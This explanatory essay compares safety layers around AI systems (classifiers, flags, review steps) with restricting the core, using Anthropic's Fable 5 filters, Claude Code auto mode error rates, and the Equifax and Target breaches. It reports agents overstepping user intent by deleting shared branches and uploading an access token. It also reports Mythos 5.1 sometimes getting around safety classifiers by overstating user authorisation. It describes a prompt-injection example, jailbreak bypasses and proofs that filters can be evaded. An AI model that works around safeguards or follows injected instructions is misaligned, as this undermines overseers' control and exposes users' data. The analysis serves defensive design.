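# Safety layers added to systems whose core stays permissive

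## The difference between a layer and a core

There are broadly two ways to make a dangerous system safer. One is to change the system itself so that it can no longer do the dangerous thing. The other is to leave it unchanged and add a safeguard around it, such as software that blocks suspicious requests, an alarm, or a colleague who has to approve each action. Much of the appeal of adding a safeguard is that the system stays as useful as it was, but if the safeguard fails, the system is as dangerous as before. Computer scientists and chemical engineers have argued over this choice since the 1970s, and AI companies now face it with their most capable models.

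Two products that the AI company Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026 are a clear example of the difference between a layer and a core. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's own tests, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of a single language model. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, and they had the same price at launch. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. The technical difference between the two is a set of classifiers around Fable. These are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building frontier AI models, and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus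 4.8, answers instead of Fable. More than 95% of early sessions involved no such switch, and Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Fable's performance in those sessions is effectively the same as Mythos's.

Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of this kind of model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The company said it went ahead because its safeguards had improved, and it has kept adjusting them since. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it trained a new classifier in response to a reported bypass. In August it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too much harmless work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Later versions have kept the same arrangement. Anthropic's *System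 Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again reports identical weights, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the same for the November versions.

The shared model is the core here. A core is the part of a system that does the work, together with everything it is able and permitted to do. Much of the worry about Mythos 5 concerns ability, such as its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Permission, or authority, covers the actions a system can take with the access, credentials and tools it holds. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, explains authority with an airline. A reservation agent is allowed to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent is also allowed to print the passenger list for his flights. The airline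 may want to keep that list from the reservation agent, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The reservation agent is able to read a printed list, but he lacks the authority to print one. A core is permissive when its ability or its authority goes well beyond what its task needs.

A layer is a safeguard around a core that leaves the core's authority and capability unchanged. A filter is a layer that automatically blocks or reroutes inputs, outputs or actions it recognises as harmful, as Fable's classifiers do. A flag marks or reports something suspicious but does not stop it. Anthropic does something close to flagging when it analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, and it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A review step holds an action until a person approves it.

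Layers are often retrofits, meaning safeguards added after a system is already designed and in use, but they can also be there from the start. Fable's classifiers shipped with the product on its first day, and they are still layers because they remove nothing from the model behind them.

### Checks with no way around them

Some checks determine what a system can do at all, rather than only surrounding it. The classic standard for identifying such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report that the consultant James Anderson and a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly avoided the problem by clearing every user of a machine for the most secret information on it and putting a barrier around the machine and its users together.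 The panel considered an attacker whom such a barrier can't stop because he is already inside, as a legitimate user who can write and run programs.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. The mechanism that enforces it has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a check is useless if an attacker can alter it. The system must always invoke it, and any exempt program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

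The panel's own example, a commercial computer of the time called the HIS 635, shows how demanding these requirements are. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for essential jobs such as input and output, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, GCOS III, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off while it acted on the user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not qualify as the checking mechanism either. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

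He also did not accept break-in tests as a substitute for verification. If a team of testers gets in, the owner learns of one flaw, but if the team fails, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure. The panel knew of no team that had failed. Anthropic's case for its classifiers rests largely on such testing, and the company does not present it as proof.

Anderson gave designers "little chance" of adding security by retrofit if they had not built it in from the start. He was judging the operating systems of 1972 against users who actively try to subvert them, and he allowed an exception. Existing machines could support a secure database service if users could only run queries and could not program at all. A check inside the query software could then examine every reference to the data, though hidden entrances left by the people who built or maintained the software would remain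 a risk. Much of the safety in this design comes from removing users' ability to program, and the check covers the queries they can still run.

Saltzer and Schroeder turn the always-invoked requirement into a general principle, complete mediation, which requires a check of authority for every access to every object. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They are also wary of software that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If coverage is the share of routes to harm that a safeguard checks, complete mediation requires full coverage.

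Fable's classifiers screen only the traffic that passes through Anthropic's service, so someone who stole the model's weights could run the core without them. In the June system card, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not think such states were prioritising this.

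Least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, is about the core rather than the check. Every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. A system can have complete mediation and very little least privilege, like an office building where a guard checks badges at every door but any badge opens all of them.

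Chemical engineers drew a similar distinction after a series of disasters. In 1974 a leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, released a cloud of cyclohexane vapour that exploded. The process converted only a little of its raw material on each pass, so the plant kept a large stock of flammable liquid circulating under pressure and above its normal boiling point. Ten years later methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate, leaked at Bhopal in India. It was one of many materials that were convenient but not essential to store, and many companies drastically cut their stocks afterwards. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz argues for avoiding hazards instead of the usual practice of identifying them and then adding protective equipment to control them. His slogan is "what you don't have, can't leak". He recommends using less of the dangerous material, replacing it with a safer one, handling it in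 a milder form, or eliminating the equipment or operation that creates the danger.

Kletz compares three defences against fire. A water spray is active: someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. It is meant to be always in place, yet the material behind it can still burn. A non-flammable material is inherently safer because it removes the possibility of fire.

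Making a plant inherently safer can make it less efficient. One of Kletz's examples is a purifier that passes helium over a very cold bed of carbon. If enough oxygen gets into the helium, the mixture of oxygen and carbon can explode. Replacing the carbon with silica gel prevents the explosion but purifies the helium less efficiently. Kletz says that none of his suggestions fits every case and that an inherently safer plant is not an absolutely safe one. *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, a later paper by Ellis in the same tradition, bluntly describes the alternative as "'bolt-on' protection that can and does fail".

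### Taking the safeguard away

One test of whether a safeguard is a layer is to imagine removing it and changing nothing else. If the system could then do all the harm the safeguard was there to prevent, the safeguard is a layer. For example, solvent in a tank protected by a water spray can still burn once the spray is removed. A tank of something non-flammable has no equivalent part to remove, and the danger would return only if someone put the solvent back.

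In this test, "everything else" has to include the system's credentials and permissions. People can change these, and the airline could give its reservation agent the passenger list tomorrow. But someone with the power to grant that access would have to decide to do so, whereas a layer can fail without anyone deciding anything, because it misses a case, crashes or is bypassed by an attacker. The entries in Anderson's table therefore count as part of the core, provided the mechanism behind them meets his requirements. If it doesn't, the program effectively has authority over whatever it can reach by bypassing that mechanism. Some safeguards are still hard to classify, including sandboxes, which confine a program to a closed environment, and safety training, which changes the model's own behaviour.

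Anthropic in effect runs this test on its own product. For each evaluation in the June system card, the company chose between Mythos 5 without safeguards, to show what the underlying model can do, and Fable 5 with safeguards, to show what an ordinary user gets. The Mythos 5 that customers receive keeps some safeguards, since Anthropic lifts them only in some areas. On tests such as developing working attacks on software, Mythos scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers those requests for it.

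The test also helps readers interpret what companies say about their systems. When it redeployed the models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, and that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. The claim about Fable 5 may well be true of the product with its filters working, but it can't be true of the core, which is the same as Mythos 5's.

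Actual risk is the risk a system poses given how well its safeguards work, and perceived risk is the risk that users, managers or regulators believe it poses. The two can differ, and people can also disagree about the risk of the same system. Three days after the launch, the US government, having learned of a reported bypass, barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Fable, with those same safeguards, posed about as much risk as models already in use.

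### One email assistant, four versions

Suppose a small accounting firm gives its office manager an AI assistant for email. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through tools. Its core is permissive because it can read everything in the inbox and send to any address, although its job is mostly to answer routine questions from existing clients. A message arrives with hidden instructions that tell any AI system reading it to forward the clients' tax returns to an outside address. Hidden instructions meant to divert an agent from its user's task are known as prompt injection. If the assistant follows them, what happens next depends on which version of the assistant the firm has.

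In the filtered version, a program inspects each outgoing message and blocks anything that looks like a leak of client data, but the tax returns still go out if it fails to recognise them. The filter is a layer because without it the assistant can send any document to anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that designers list what a system may do and refuse everything else, a principle they call fail-safe defaults. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, and the person it blocks soon complains. The filter works from a list of prohibitions instead, where a mistake tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

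The flagged version sends the message and puts a warning on the office manager's screen. The assistant can do exactly as much with the flag as without it, but the firm now knows about the message, which can be very useful. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of protection compromise recording. One of their examples is a general who learns that the enemy has his plan and can draw up another. Another is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief will get in but the owner will see the damage. Tax returns fit this poorly because the firm can't replace its clients' leaked financial information as the general can replace his plan. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that in computers, a clever attacker can often repair the damage and erase the record of it.

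With a review step, the assistant writes the message and the software holds it until the office manager clicks to approve. This resembles a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. Saltzer and Schroeder favor such arrangements because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to cause a loss. The benefit depends on the keys being separate, and a manager who relies on the assistant's own summary when she approves a message has largely given up that separation. Removing the review step lets the assistant send messages to anyone again. By contrast, an assistant that can only save drafts, which the manager sends from her own mail program, has no authority to send in the first place. This difference does little good if she sends every draft unread.

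In the last version, the firm restricts what the assistant's account can do. The mail server accepts a message from that account only if the recipient is on a list of existing clients and colleagues, which the assistant cannot edit. The hidden instructions may work on the model as well as before, but it cannot email the outside address. This restriction works without detecting the tax returns or the attack. There is no filter to switch off, so someone at the firm would have to give the account wider authority to remove the restriction.

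How well the restriction works depends largely on where it is enforced. If the list is in the assistant's own software, but the assistant's password still lets it send to anyone, then the list is a filter with an unusually strict rule, and whoever gets past the software can send to anyone. The same is true if the assistant can add contacts. Saltzer and Schroeder show how far such questions extend. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read file X, one has to ask whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

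Even with the list in the right place, the assistant can send one client's tax return to another client, or to a colleague whose account an attacker controls, and it still reads the entire inbox. The list makes the assistant safer but somewhat worse at its job, because unlike the other three versions, it can't reply to a stranger who writes to ask about becoming a client. A firm that depends on such enquiries might reasonably reject the restriction and choose among the filter, the flag and the review step instead.

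## What filters can and cannot recognise

If the accounting firm chooses the filter, its safety depends on how well a program can tell a leak from ordinary business. Suppose the assistant is about to email a client's tax return to an address the firm has never written to. This could be theft, or the client may have asked the firm to send the return to her mortgage lender. The two emails could be identical, including the attachment, in which case a filter that reads only outgoing mail would have to block both or let both through.

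Most filters around AI systems are classifiers, which check whether a piece of text, such as a request, an answer or a command, belongs to a category like "harmful". Many compute a score and block everything above a threshold. Developers can make a classifier by training a small model on labelled examples or by giving a general-purpose model written instructions about what to block.

The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that a filter lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Some harmless cases look more suspicious than some dangerous ones, so a stricter threshold blocks more of both. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Lowering both rates at once takes a better classifier or more information about each case.

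### Two checks in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a filter in everyday use. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asks the user to approve these actions. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides instead. In incidents the company had logged, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user would have allowed.

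An agent might do damage through overeagerness, an honest mistake, a prompt injection or a goal of its own. The classifier's defence in each case is to block the action, but its designers tuned it for overeagerness and mistakes because they had real examples of those.

Some actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files, since that changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Many users had already given Claude Code standing permission to run any script, and auto mode suspends such permissions because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the check. Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions to suspend will always be incomplete.

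The classifier is a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written instructions. It has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, switching off logs, and searching for credentials that the user never mentioned. A quick check first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If the quick check passes an action, the action runs. Otherwise, a slower check reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. This saves money because the model reasons about only the small share of actions that look suspicious.

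Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data out.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the quick check has stopped, so adding it cannot catch anything new and was almost certain to cause some rise in misses. But it is quite selective. Judging by the figures, it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick check stops and about 11% of the overeager ones.

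The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses out of 52, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. A classifier may well find those harder to recognise too.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that 10 of the 10,000 actions reaching the classifier are dangerous. At these rates, both checks together would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless actions, so only one blocked action in six would be dangerous. The quick check alone would stop about 9 but also block around 850 harmless actions. Adding the slower check therefore spares users about 810 interruptions but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if the action deletes a file that someone can restore, but terrible if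 it wipes a company's customer database.

The ratio of false alarms to real catches also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter would still block 40 harmless ones, and users would see about 50 false alarms for every real catch. The miss rate would be the same as before, but the filter would seem much more annoying and much less useful.

A false alarm in auto mode usually does little harm. The agent receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and it usually finds one. But this also gives an agent that is pursuing a dangerous action several tries. Auto mode stops the agent and consults the user only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If every try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would succeed at least once about 43% of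 the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that recognises one deletion will probably recognise a near copy of it. Still, the risk over a whole session can be much higher than the miss rate for a single action.

Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and says it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

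### When the danger depends on permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, and the agent decides to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier recognises the overwriting but treats the vague request as consent. The company tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

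Consent matters less in the artificial data leaks, because sending a file of passwords to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user said earlier. This may be why the filter missed only 5.7% of them, though artificial cases may also be easier than real ones.

More information does not always help a filter judge whether a user consented to an action. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Its designers removed this material because an agent can write a persuasive justification for a bad action, and a web page can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put it back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Without it, however, if the agent cancels a computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. A version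 that received only the commands missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A separate program scans what the agent is about to read and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

The worry about persuasive agents is realistic. Anthropic reports in its September system card that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

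Fable's classifiers handle requests from strangers and may be unable to tell who has permission to do the work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include breaking into a system to test its security, which some professionals do routinely. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, lean towards defence, and benign uses include debugging and installing security patches. In the high-risk group, legitimate and harmful work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A tester hired by a bank and a thief may type the same request, so Fable blocks both.

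The company gets the missing information another way, by vetting organisations and giving Mythos to those it approves. This moves the decision to an earlier point, where someone can check who the customer is, but it doesn't make the classifier any better at recognising intent.

For everyone else, Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so many of Fable's false alarms were deliberate. A large margin also offers some protection against people who try to trick the classifiers, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only the harmless requests within the margin.

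Harmful and useful biology can look very similar. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

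The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier, rather than just loosening its threshold. Fable now usually answers people's questions about their lab results itself, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure measures only the drop in how often the filter triggers, so it can't show whether the filter also misses more harmful requests.

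The same caution applies to the launch figure, which was that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. It counts both justified and mistaken blocks, and it averages over many people who never ask about a restricted subject. In June, a biologist would have run into the filter constantly, while a novelist might never have noticed it.

Filters can also raise false alarms on work unrelated to the restricted subjects. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic published in September. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks that did not involve cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests happened while the fallback model was answering, so rerouting a request may carry some risk of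 its own.

### Proofs about filters

A filter can have the right information and still fail because it lacks the computing power to work out what a text means. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) study this failure mathematically, for filters on both prompts and outputs.

The theorem on prompts applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones, and writing them takes about as much computation as writing innocent ones. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve.

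"Cannot distinguish" has a precise meaning here. The probability that the filter blocks an adversarial prompt is almost exactly the probability that it blocks an innocent one:

P(block | adversarial) ≈ P(block | innocent)

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate, and the left-hand side is one minus the miss rate, so the two error rates add up to about 100%. A filter with auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate would miss about 99.6% of these adversarial prompts, and one that missed only 17% would have to block 83% of innocent prompts. Adjusting the threshold can't help, because the filter does no better than blocking a fixed share of prompts at random.

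Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the filter is much faster than the model. They argue that if a trusted filter were as powerful as the model, its owner could simply use the filter instead. Someone would also have to make sure that such a powerful filter was itself safe. The assumption fits Fable, whose classifiers are smaller than the model they surround. It is less obviously true of auto mode, where the classifier is a capable language model, although it has very little time in the quick check.

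Two further theorems drop the speed assumption but require the model to help the attacker, for example through a shared secret key. No filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for an efficient program, can then separate the prompts. This would matter mainly if someone had deliberately built or corrupted the model to do this.

A filter that reads the model's answers as well as the prompts can still fail to recognise harm. The theorem on outputs shows, again assuming that the cryptographic puzzles exist, that every language model has a counterpart of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client.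 Each line of such a plan might look reasonable, and the harm would lie in its consequences.

Filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it face a similar barrier, which the paper connects to watermarks, hidden marks in a model's output. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then some harmful prompts can survive a filter limited to those edits.

The models in these proofs are artificial, and Ball and colleagues describe the behaviour of the one in the main theorem as "contrived and deliberately pathological". They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but it doesn't show that Fable or any other commercial system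 has the weakness.

The theorem on outputs is further from practice than the theorem on prompts, because its proof relies on a specially chosen standard of harm as well as a specially chosen model. Companies start with harms they already care about, such as stolen passwords or instructions for a weapon, and some of these are much easier to recognise than a subtly unfair business plan.

The theorems also prove that undetectable prompts exist for some models, but not how often a filter will miss the prompts people actually send. Auto mode's 17% is a frequency measured on real behaviour. A filter could be useless against the worst possible attacker and still stop most accidents, which auto mode's designers mainly had in mind.

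The proofs cover filters that have no full access to the model's weights or internal computations when in use, though the filters' developers may send the model prompts and study its answers during training. They don't cover a filter that reads those internals. The theorem on prompts also doesn't cover a later review of stored prompts that can use as much computation as the model did. The theorems support the claim that no outside filter can come with a guarantee for every possible model, which is narrower than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety can't come from filters external to the model.

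Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in existing models. They put several kinds of filter around a range of current models, sent adversarial prompts, and increased the filters' budgets for examining possible answers. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the budgets grew, then levelled off above zero for every combination of model and filter.

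The experiment is weak evidence about good filters because its filters relied heavily on keywords, as did the labels for harmful outputs. An innocent answer containing the wrong word could be labelled harmful, so some of the remaining harm may be mislabelling. The filter that Dutt and colleagues describe as inspired by access to the model's internals only added simple measures of length and confidence to its risk score, so it does little to test whether a filter that really reads the internals could do better.

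In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed.

### Fable under attack

Anthropic says in its launch post for Fable 5 that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It says it aims to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly" for it to notice and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. By this standard, a filter largely succeeds if an attacker needs weeks of skilled work to find a bypass and the company then sees the attack in its stored traffic and closes the gap.

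The argument depends on the attacker having to come back. Someone stealing data from many organisations needs a bypass that keeps working, which gives the company a chance to catch him. But if one answer is enough to cause the harm, detection may come too late, and the chance of missing that one attempt matters more. This may partly explain why the company was so much more cautious about biology, where it thinks misuse could be catastrophic.

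Fable did well in testing before launch, by the company's own standard. Participants in an external bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. SC World puts the total at about 100,000 attempts, two of which produced jailbreaks that worked for a specific task. Another outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic reports that Fable complied with none of them.

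An internal test gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns of conversation to complete a short offensive task, and let it go back and try again whenever Fable blocked it. According to SC World, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, so the classifiers made attacks much harder, but a persistent attacker still succeeded occasionally. Most of the tasks were simple, and the company had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

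The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had only brief access to the system before launch, but it made progress towards a universal jailbreak without finding one. That result deserves at least as much weight as the bounty's 1,000 hours, because a small group of specialists may get further in a few days than many casual participants, and serious attackers are more likely to resemble the specialists.

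After the launch, people also disagreed about what counted as a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards almost immediately, while the company said it was not a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the government's order of June 12. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign nationals from other users in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. It then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

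On this evidence Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, because the request fell within the safety margin, where Fable blocks things that are unlikely to be dangerous. That is a reasonable argument that the product posed little risk at the time. But the filter had still missed something it was supposed to block, and people outside the company had no simple way to know what else the technique might bypass. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that every safeguard in use has such weaknesses, so recalling models over a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

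The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it would block a new technique. The classifier also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, a drawback that Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to the company, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

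The episode led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for jailbreak severity. It is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. One example involves Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same output would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

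Each miss by a filter helps attackers more when a new model is further ahead of the tools they already have, even if the filter is as accurate as before. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity safety margin because the model had become more capable. It also improved the classifiers enough that they produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and it found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category. The model behind the filters improved again in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judges it moderately more capable than its predecessor.

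## Flags that detect but do not stop

A filter's false alarm stops somebody's work, while a mistaken flag usually takes up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. An organisation can therefore make its flags more sensitive than its filters. But a flag prevents harm only if someone sees it, recognises that the danger is real, has the power to act, and acts in time.

The chance that a flag leads to someone stopping the harm is the product of the chances at these four links, where each is the chance that the link holds given that the earlier ones did:

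P(stopped | flagged) = P(seen) × P(judged dangerous) × P(able to act) × P(in time)

If each link holds 90% of the time, people stop about 66% of the dangerous cases that the system flags. Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions. If the system also misses dangerous cases at that rate, people stop about 54% of all dangerous cases. If any link fails completely, improving the others doesn't help.

### The blind device at Equifax

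Equifax, one of the three major US credit reporting companies, had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a kind of electronic credential, to inspect encrypted traffic. The certificate expired and nobody replaced it, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, attackers began taking personal data out over encrypted connections on May 13, 2017, and continued for about 76 days. They accessed the records of at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

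Official accounts differ on how long the device's certificate had been expired. GAO says it expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months without renewal. The figures may run to different end dates, but adding the two and a half months of the theft to GAO's figure still gives only about a year. On either account, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the theft.

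The other steps seem to have worked. On July 29 an administrator doing routine checks found the fault, renewed the certificate and then recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses involved and, the next day, took the affected website offline. A working device might therefore have cut the theft from months to days, although an alert on an ordinary day in May might have received less attention.

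A broken flag is easy to overlook because it raises no alerts, just like a working flag when there is nothing to detect. If Equifax's monitoring device had blocked all the traffic it could not read instead of letting it through, employees would probably have complained within hours. The House committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. An organisation can catch such failures by regularly running a harmless simulated attack and checking that an alert arrives.

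In March, the government's computer emergency team had also warned Equifax about the software flaw that the attackers later used. Equifax forwarded the warning to its administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, and the people responsible for the repair never received it.

The core made both failures much more damaging. The attackers entered a website for disputing errors in credit reports, which used three databases. From there they found unencrypted usernames and passwords that opened 48 unrelated databases, and they were able to run about 9,000 queries because the frequency of queries wasn't limited. A working device could have revealed the theft sooner, but it would not have changed what someone inside the website could reach.

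### Alerts that people dismiss

The US retailer Target had working alarms when thieves stole data from about 40 million payment cards in late 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside analyses rather than its own forensic work. By this account, security software raised urgent alerts on November 30, when the attackers installed programs to move stolen data out of the network, and again around December 2, when they updated the programs. The first alerts came about two days before data began to leave on December 2, but Target's security team did not react. The company testified that it learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it on December 12.

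The software could also have deleted the malicious programs automatically, which would have made it a filter rather than a flag, but Target had turned that setting off. The Senate staff don't explain why, though one possible reason is that deleting a legitimate program by mistake could disrupt a retailer's systems in its busiest season. They do suggest that the team may have ignored the alerts because of their generic name, "malware.binary". If the system often raised alarms, these may have looked like more false ones.

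Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, but doctors can usually override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

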